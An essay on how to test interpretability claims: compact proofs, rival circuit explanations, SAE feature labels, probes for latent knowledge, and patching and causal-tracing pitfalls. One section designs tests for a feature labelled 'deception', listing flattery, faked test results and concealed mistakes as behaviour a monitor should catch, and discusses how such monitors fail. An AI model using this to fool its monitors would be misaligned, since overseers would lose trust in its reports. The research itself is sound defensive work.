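For example, if the correct answer leads by at least 10 points and the difference between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 6, it still leads by at least 4. The program doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. If the explanation is badly wrong, the idealised network will be far from the real one, the possible reduction will be large, and the guarantee will drop towards 0%.

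Running the network on all 14,400 questions gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, so a proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work than that. The new account allows such a proof because the idealised network is so symmetrical that one run gives its lead on every question.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Running a network on every question took an average of 2.20 seconds and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4%, while the program based on cosets guaranteed 0%.

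The 50.4% average combines two very different groups. About half the networks received a guarantee near 100%, and most of the others received 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many did not fit their account. Some used more than one direction, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Excluding these networks left 55, with a mean guarantee of 91.7%. That figure makes the account look better than it should, because Wu and colleagues looked for exclusions after seeing which guarantees had failed, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how widely the account holds.

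A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for an explanation, since a badly wrong one could hardly produce it. It also limits how far rival explanations can differ. If two explanations gave tight guarantees for the same network, their idealised networks would both have to be close to the real one, and therefore to each other.

A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, so an account that is true but incomplete can easily score zero. The coset account leaves a lot open. Many choices of input numbers would cancel in the right places, but only some would let the network answer well. It also puts few constraints on the output weights and doesn't mention the fixed adjustment b(z), which turned out to be large. The score also depends on how the explanation is translated into a program, and Wu and colleagues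 acknowledge that they may have made the coset program more pessimistic than necessary. All the networks they examined showed the coset pattern, including the half that their own account failed to explain.

Compact proofs are still far from practical for language models. In this case, they saved about a second and a half on a network with one hidden layer, and only after researchers had worked out nearly everything about it.

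### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The permutation dispute might have been an unusual case. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how common such conflicts are by using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a quantity that can have only one value given the data and the assumptions. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity.

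Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to each neuron that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

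Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could implement it. Their test was interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching interventions. Suppose inputs A and B are both on. In the first algorithm, "at least one" is true and "not both" is false, so the output is 0. Copying in the value of "not both" from a run in which only B is on makes both conditions true, so the algorithm outputs 1. If certain neurons implement "not both", copying their activations from the second run into the first should make the network output 1 as well. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

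Some of these differences are harmless. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in what the last neuron would do if both of its inputs were off, which never happens when the network runs normally. Counting them as separate explanations makes the problem look larger than it is, and an intervention that forced both inputs off could distinguish them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed tests that used interventions.

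As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because fewer neurons were left over.

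Language models are much larger, but they also learn far more tasks, so these counts do not show how many explanations a language model's behaviour would have. Méloux and colleagues also examined one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much, because it could not single out one candidate. An extra neuron is also a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

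### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a variable in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a few neurons. Researchers therefore look for a reversible function, called a map, that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable. They train the map until interventions on those coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts. This approach rests on the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a simplified version of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

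The theory does not restrict how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. Their proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
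- Some activation at each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second assumption is important because if every input leaves its own trace in the activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and supply an activation that produces the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network computes.

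Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification task. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". A flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A test that random models pass every time provides no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm.

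Linear maps, the usual choice, did better. For the largest model, a linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to a perfect match only once training was complete. But choosing a linear map means assuming that the network encodes the variable linearly, which may be part of what a researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption here but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

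The theorem shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On a simpler task, one of three algorithms never scored above about 50%, which is chance, even with the flexible map. More importantly, the maps for the language models failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. A map that had captured how the model handles word order should have worked for any names. New names are therefore a much more severe test than new sentences with the old names, and researchers can run this test without first deciding how complicated a map should be.

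### Explanations nobody has thought of

Méloux and colleagues could list rival explanations for XOR because they considered only those made of a few logical operations. Usually nobody has such a list. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised this problem for physics when he asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Konstantinou quotes him in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022), a set of notes on eliminative inference, which means accepting a theory because all its competitors have failed.

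The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned Duhem's question into an argument from history:

1. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to their best theories, including some that the evidence of the time supported equally well.
2. Present scientists are probably in the same position.
3. So we should not believe present theories that rest on eliminating the known competitors.

The permutation case is a small example of this pattern. Stander and colleagues compared the coset account with the matrix multiplication account and found the coset account better, but the teams behind these two accounts had not thought of the one that Wu and colleagues later proposed.

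According to *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction*, Stanford aims his argument at the most fundamental domains of science and accepts that eliminative inference often works in everyday life, where people can think of the relevant possibilities. Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Researchers can see every weight and rerun any experiment, which no physicist can do with the early universe. But two teams had these advantages when they studied the permutation networks and still missed part of the mechanism.

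Mayo's piecemeal approach offers a partial answer, because a narrow question may have few enough possible answers for a researcher to cover them all. In an exchange with the philosopher Alan Chalmers, Mayo (2021) also rejects the objection that someone could always construct a rival that fits the data. That objection would apply equally to a true hypothesis, so it would probably lead us to reject the truth. A narrow claim that has passed its tests can also still hold whichever broader theory turns out to be right, as with the 1919 eclipse.

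For the permutation networks, too, only the claims about the whole algorithm had to change. The newest account keeps the narrow claims that a given neuron's input takes nearly the same value throughout each coset and that its weights come from one representation.

But the piecemeal approach does not remove the problem entirely. The absolute-value experiment also addressed a narrow question, and its result misled because nobody had yet noticed that the s/2 terms might cancel in a network without cosets. The approach also gives up a valuable implication of a complete description of an algorithm, that nothing important has been left out. Narrow findings carry that implication only if someone has also tested for what might be missing.

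### What to claim when several explanations survive

One response is to claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 algorithms of limited depth that compute XOR against one XOR network, and only four matched it perfectly. All four check whether both inputs are on, check whether at least one is on, and combine the results. The four algorithms could be matched to the neurons in 12 ways, and all 12 assigned the first check to the same neuron. They differed in how two other neurons handled the second check. A researcher could therefore report that the shared neuron encodes whether both inputs are on, and leave the rest open.

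A claim of this kind holds whichever known rival is correct, but a new rival could still overturn it. How much the rivals share also depends on which explanations the researcher allows. If any nonlinear map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the surviving explanations may have nothing in common beyond the network's outputs. Researchers who report shared findings therefore have to state which explanations they allowed and why.

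Another response is to judge explanations by their use. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation might not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or lets people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an engineer who wants to stop a model from producing a certain kind of text may not care which of two circuits is the real one, as long as the fix works on the text the model will encounter.

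This standard is easier to test, because the engineer can measure whether the fix works. Its weakness is that rival explanations may agree in every tested situation and disagree elsewhere. The two interpretations of the XOR circuit that differed only on an impossible combination of inputs are equally useful until someone changes the network to make that combination possible. Success in tested situations is not enough for safety researchers, who often want to understand internals so that they can predict behaviour in untested ones.

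When a decision concerns conditions that researchers can reproduce, testing an explanation's usefulness under those conditions is more direct than trying to find the one true mechanism. For conditions they cannot reproduce, they should work out what each surviving explanation predicts. They need to choose between the explanations only if those predictions differ, and choosing requires an experiment that they can run now and for which the explanations also predict different results.

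## Feature labels: whether a feature means what it is said to mean

Rival explanations can also fit a single feature. Suppose a researcher lists the texts on which a feature is most active, finds that they all mention coffee, and labels the feature "coffee". The same list might fit "hot drinks" or "words that begin with *coff*", but under each label the feature should be active on a different set of texts outside the list.

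A large SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. *ScopeSAE* (2026) took 100 features at random from those that were active often enough, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the texts on which each was most active, and asked it for a description and an interpretability score. Some pipelines then check the label by having a language model apply it to other texts, as Heap and colleagues did for SAEs on random networks. Researchers may also steer with the feature and see whether the output changes to match the label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) claims little for its labels, treating them as "brief interpretability anchors".

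### What the strongest activations leave out

A feature's strongest activations are a small and unusual sample of its behaviour. The feature may respond to something else at weaker levels or on texts from another source. The concept named in its label may also appear in texts on which the feature is inactive, and a list of activating texts cannot include those.

Two measures separate these errors. A feature's precision is the share of its activations on which the labelled concept is present. Its recall is the share of cases with the concept present on which the feature is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the dataset contains "Tom" in no other context, the pipeline will probably label the feature "Tom" and give the label a perfect score, because the check draws on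 the same dataset. As a detector of "Tom", the feature has perfect precision but poor recall. (Papers that score the label instead of the feature use the two terms the other way round.)

The same paper informally checks how common such errors are. It used language models to turn labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activations. The two agreed almost perfectly for about half of the features. The other labels were too broad, to varying degrees. Automated scores can miss overly broad labels because, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the early scoring methods mainly rewarded a label for covering the feature's activations, so a broad, inaccurate label could score well. Different scoring methods can also give the same label conflicting scores, and *DECODE* (2026) points out that no ground truth exists to show which is right.

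### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled single neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most. The top Quora questions for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described events, while the top sentences from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear and consistent label for the neuron.

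Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions in BERT's activation space (82%), so a clear pattern is very weak evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

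Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and puts each dataset's sentences in their own region. So the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, and the topic depends on the dataset. Some directions had a more general meaning. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27% of the neuron–word pairs tested on novels and 23% on one of the Wikipedia datasets, but for only 7.4% on both.

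They advised testing labels on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by drawing each neuron's examples from at least two sections of a varied collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts.

### A direction labelled "knowledge"

A researcher can also start with the label and search for a direction that meets some criterion for it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model knows even when its output is false. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ answering "Yes" and x⁻ answering "No", and recorded the model's activations on both. They then trained a linear probe, p, to give the probability that a text is true. The probe never saw the correct answers.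 Training minimised only this loss, averaged over the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for giving both a probability of 50%. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

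The probe's average accuracy over ten datasets was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was a good test of one rival explanation, that the probe only reads off the answer the model is about to give.

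It did not test whether some other feature would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the word "banana", can satisfy it perfectly. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

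The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, they asked for the sentiment of film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probe's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt stated whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, and the probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. In a third experiment, the examples showed Alice answering wrongly only when the topic was a company. Nearly half of the probes predicted her wrong answer for companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. An ordinary probe trained on correct answers worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations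 still contained the information.

This refutes the claim that few other features would satisfy the criterion, which was the main support for the label "knowledge". The accuracy figures are still valid, but they show only that the direction agreed with the truth on those datasets, where truth may have been the most prominent difference between the texts. Farquhar and colleagues are also cautious about their own replacement label, since the probe in the second experiment might track Alice's opinion or just whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match.

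### Features that are inactive when the concept is present

A label that fits every activating example can still fail on recall. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied a concept with an undisputed right answer, the first letter of a word. An SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature was inactive on "short", a word the model could spell. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

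Chanin and colleagues checked which feature carried the information. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. When they removed the part of that feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

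This happens because the SAE's training objective includes a sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can represent both facts with one feature. If the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and each has length 1, keeping them separate takes two activations of 1, for a penalty proportional to 2. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the original just as well with one activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41 on the same scale. Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on a toy dataset with four known features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned to switch the general feature off whenever the specific one was present.

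"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. The paper's count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaced it. The general feature's label needs narrowing to something like "starts with S, except in some words", and a list of its top-activating words would not reveal the exceptions.

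A change of language can cause a similar failure. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". In English, it ranked a sentence that mentioned a living room above one that didn't 99% of the time. After they translated the sentences into French, it did so only 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

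### Coffee features in Llama 3.1

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that people can use these features to steer the models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to replicate these results on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. It used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature labels written by a language model.

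The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German, and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more relevant to coffee. With moderate steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for sadness, phrases like "would have", and lists also behaved as labelled.

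Other labels failed simple checks. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked what people had lowered at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature's activations and steering effects were therefore consistent with each other but not with its label. Someone who steered only with prompts about drinks could have taken the results as confirming the label. A feature labelled "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to photographic exposure.

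When features had similar labels, the labels were a poor guide to how the features differed. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms that fit its label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more than the other four. The feature labelled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". A feature in another layer had a label about climate change but was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

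Steering was also fragile. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took twice the strength to get tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.

These are selected examples from one small model, so they do not show what share of labels are wrong or refute Anthropic's findings about its own, much larger model and SAEs. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few faults this easy to find are a concern if safety depends on the labels. I agree, because these faults show that the labelling process misses errors that testing a few well-chosen words would have caught.

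### Comparison with a plain probe

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Under standard conditions, the SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2% of tasks. They also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or the text was of an unfamiliar kind.

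A weaker baseline could have hidden this. When the SAE probes used every token instead of only the last, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. Once the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline.

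Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Their test included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words. A plain linear probe was almost perfect even on the jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that appeared only in the test data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

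These comparisons count against labelling any one of the features "harmful intent". They also mean a high score for detecting a concept is not evidence that a feature is the model's own unit for that concept, because a fitted direction can score as well or better. But they don't show that the features' labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly.

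Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs by distinguishing two uses. The negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it. They argue that SAEs are more valuable for finding concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a news headline. They add that SAEs are starting to do better on known concepts too, especially if cost matters.

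This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses. A wrong label does little harm if the researcher then tests the proposed concept on new headlines without using the SAE. Smith and colleagues themselves found SAEs useful for spotting misleading patterns in their datasets, such as prompts of one class ending in brackets. The defence offers less support for a monitor that relies on a feature's label, or for treating an SAE as a complete list of a model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading types of SAE on artificial data with known features, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variance.

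### What a severe test of a label requires

To test a label severely, the researcher has to turn it into predictions and set the threshold for counting the feature as active before seeing the results. The label "related to coffee" is so vague that almost any result could fit it, so the researcher might instead predict that the feature will be active on *espresso* and inactive on *coffin*, which the results could contradict.

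The test texts should come from sources that weren't used in the labelling, because the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied showed consistent patterns within each dataset. Changing the language, format or topic makes for a harder test than taking another sample of the same kind of text.

The most informative texts are near misses, which separate the label from its closest rivals. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors. A neuron active on all of them could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model is biased if the neuron stands for "doctor" and makes the model choose masculine words, but a neuron that stands for "male" may only be expressing the gender stated in the text. Thousands more sentences about male doctors would not show which one the neuron stands for, but sentences about female doctors and male teachers would.

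Measuring both precision and recall requires two samples. For precision, the researcher draws texts on which the feature is active, weakly as well as strongly, and checks whether the concept is present. For recall, the researcher collects texts that contain the concept, without using the feature to find them, and checks how often the feature is active. Precision also depends on the base rate, as in Howson's disease example. If a feature is active on 90% of texts about coffee and 1% of other texts, its precision is 99% when half of the texts are about coffee, but only about 8% when one in 1,000 is.

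Finally, a test should compare the feature with a simple baseline, such as a keyword search or a linear probe trained on the same examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that often distinguished AI-written text from human writing, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Comparing the feature with a rule based only on the last character would have exposed the problem.

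### Testing the label "deception"

Suppose an SAE feature is most active on texts about lies, fraud and betrayal, and a language model labels it "deception". A developer might want to treat the feature's activity as a sign that the model being studied is deceiving its user. That claim is far more specific than the label, and each kind of text below could show it to be false.

| Test text | What the claim predicts | Rival label |
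|---|---|---|
| A news report about a fraud trial | Inactive | The topic of deception |
| A story in which a character lies, written at the user's request | Inactive | Anyone's lies, including a character's |
| A false answer that the model also gives when it has no reason to mislead | Inactive | False statements |
| An honest answer given despite an incentive to lie | Inactive | Situations that invite lying |
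| An honest refusal of a harmful request | Inactive | Harmful content |
| A true but misleading answer | Active | False statements |
| A lie told in French | Active | English words about lying |
| Flattery, faked test results and concealed mistakes | Active on all three | One kind of deception |

Character lies are a particular worry. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and characters, so a direction that tracks one of these could be mistaken for one that tracks the model's own knowledge. In the last row, the concern is absorption. If the SAE has a separate feature for faked test results, the general deception feature may be inactive in exactly those cases. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would matter.

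The hardest step is finding genuine examples of deception, because the researcher has to know what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues say there is no well-defined procedure for finding this out. Researchers can partly work around the problem by choosing questions that the model always answers correctly under neutral conditions, then giving it a reason to answer falsely. Its false answers are then unlikely to be honest mistakes. But the incentive itself changes the activations, so the researcher also needs the honest answers in the fourth row, which come from prompts with the same incentive.

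If the feature passed every test except the one with the story, the researcher could relabel it "lies told by the model or by a character". That label might well be correct, but the researcher would have chosen it to fit the failure, so it would need its own test on new texts.

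## Interventions: what ablation, patching and steering can refute

All of these tests observe when the feature is active, so a feature could pass every one and still be a by-product that no later component uses. Intervening on the feature would usually reveal this. If a researcher overwrites the "deception" feature and the model still deceives as before, the feature was probably not driving the deception.

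An intervention is a severe test of a claim only if it changes the thing the claim is about and little else. Otherwise the claim can pass the test despite being false, or fail it despite being true.

### Damage and backups

Replacing a component's output can disrupt the network even if the component carries no information about the input. Suppose a component always outputs a value near 10. Setting it to zero could disrupt every later component that has adapted to the 10, and a researcher who saw performance collapse might wrongly conclude that the component does the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that zeros and random noise can both push a model far from its usual activations. Averages and activations from other inputs stay closer to normal. They remove only the information that varies among the chosen inputs.

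Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, unless the researcher has also ablated the likely backups.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

A more surprising error can occur when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies a single number from input to output. Of its three hidden units, units 1 and 3 each receive the input, and unit 2 receives nothing. The output is 0 times unit 1, plus 2 times unit 2, plus 1 times unit 3.

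| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row uses a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. It sets their sum to 5, the value from the other run, and leaves their difference at 1. The two units therefore become 3 and 2, and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input.

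In normal operation it does not do this. Unit 1 varies with the input but is not connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Patching either unit alone does not change the output. Patching along the mixed direction does, because it uses the variation in unit 1 to make unit 2 nonzero, while unit 3, which normally carries the number, stays at 1.

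Steering can succeed even more easily, because the researcher supplies the change directly. Adding 2 to unit 2's activation raises the output by 4, so the researcher can control the output through unit 2, even though its activation never changes when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after that layer, which carries the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers.

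The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that later computation can't read. It can be large in an MLP, because the layer compresses 3,072 internal numbers into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything downstream. (For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name movers cannot read.)

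The residual-stream direction passes all three checks. For the MLP direction, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so a strong effect from a trained direction is poor evidence that the real MLP had learned anything about them.

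### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Their team includes developers of distributed alignment search and is different from the Wu and colleagues who studied permutation networks. The reply argues that Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about how networks represent information, and that a good method should be able to find such facts.

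Their technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction look wrong. In the three-unit network, unit 3 carries the input, but Wu and colleagues calculate that after this removal, patching its direction from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

That figure depends on a choice of scale. The remainder of the direction is a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. Stretching it to length 1 first, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5, so nothing is lost. But stretching also gives 5 for the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2, because the two remainders differ only in length, so both directions pass the check. Without stretching, both lose most of their effect. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the check works, and the contrast between the two places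 in GPT-2 small is better evidence that it does.

Wu and colleagues also question whether there was much of an effect to explain. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, rates were around 85%. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, since several components usually contribute to one signal and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

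The two teams also disagree about what counts as a network's real mechanism. If the three-unit network is described in certain rotated coordinates, the mixed direction is the one that carries the input. The network then resembles a calculation like x − x + x, in which two contributions normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but they think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components in a language model contains strong signals that cancel almost perfectly. They acknowledge that their argument assumes the boundaries between heads and MLPs are meaningful.

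The teams agree on the original question about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could change about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream, but only 4% by intervening on the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Neither team defends the claim one would have drawn from the trained MLP direction, and they disagree mostly about what to call the effect.

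Their experiments also show how patching can miss a signal. A direction trained within any single attention head of layer 8 changed 0% of answers. The layer's two S-inhibition heads together reached less than 20%, compared with about 48% for the whole layer's attention output. Someone who tested one head at a time would have concluded that no head in the layer carries the order of the names.

### Locating facts in a model

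The best-known case of an intervention that seemed to confirm a location involves factual knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
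2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In one GPT-J example, noise reduced the probability from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early to middle layers.

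Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, which rewrites one fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP. They reasoned that if the MLPs identified by tracing store facts, editing should work best there. They tried ROME at various layers and tokens and found that it worked best at the last token of the subject, where edits to the middle layers carried over most reliably to reworded prompts. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

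Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the same idea one fact at a time. Tracing places many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual editing range. If tracing finds where a fact is, editing a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer. Across 652 facts GPT-J knew, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

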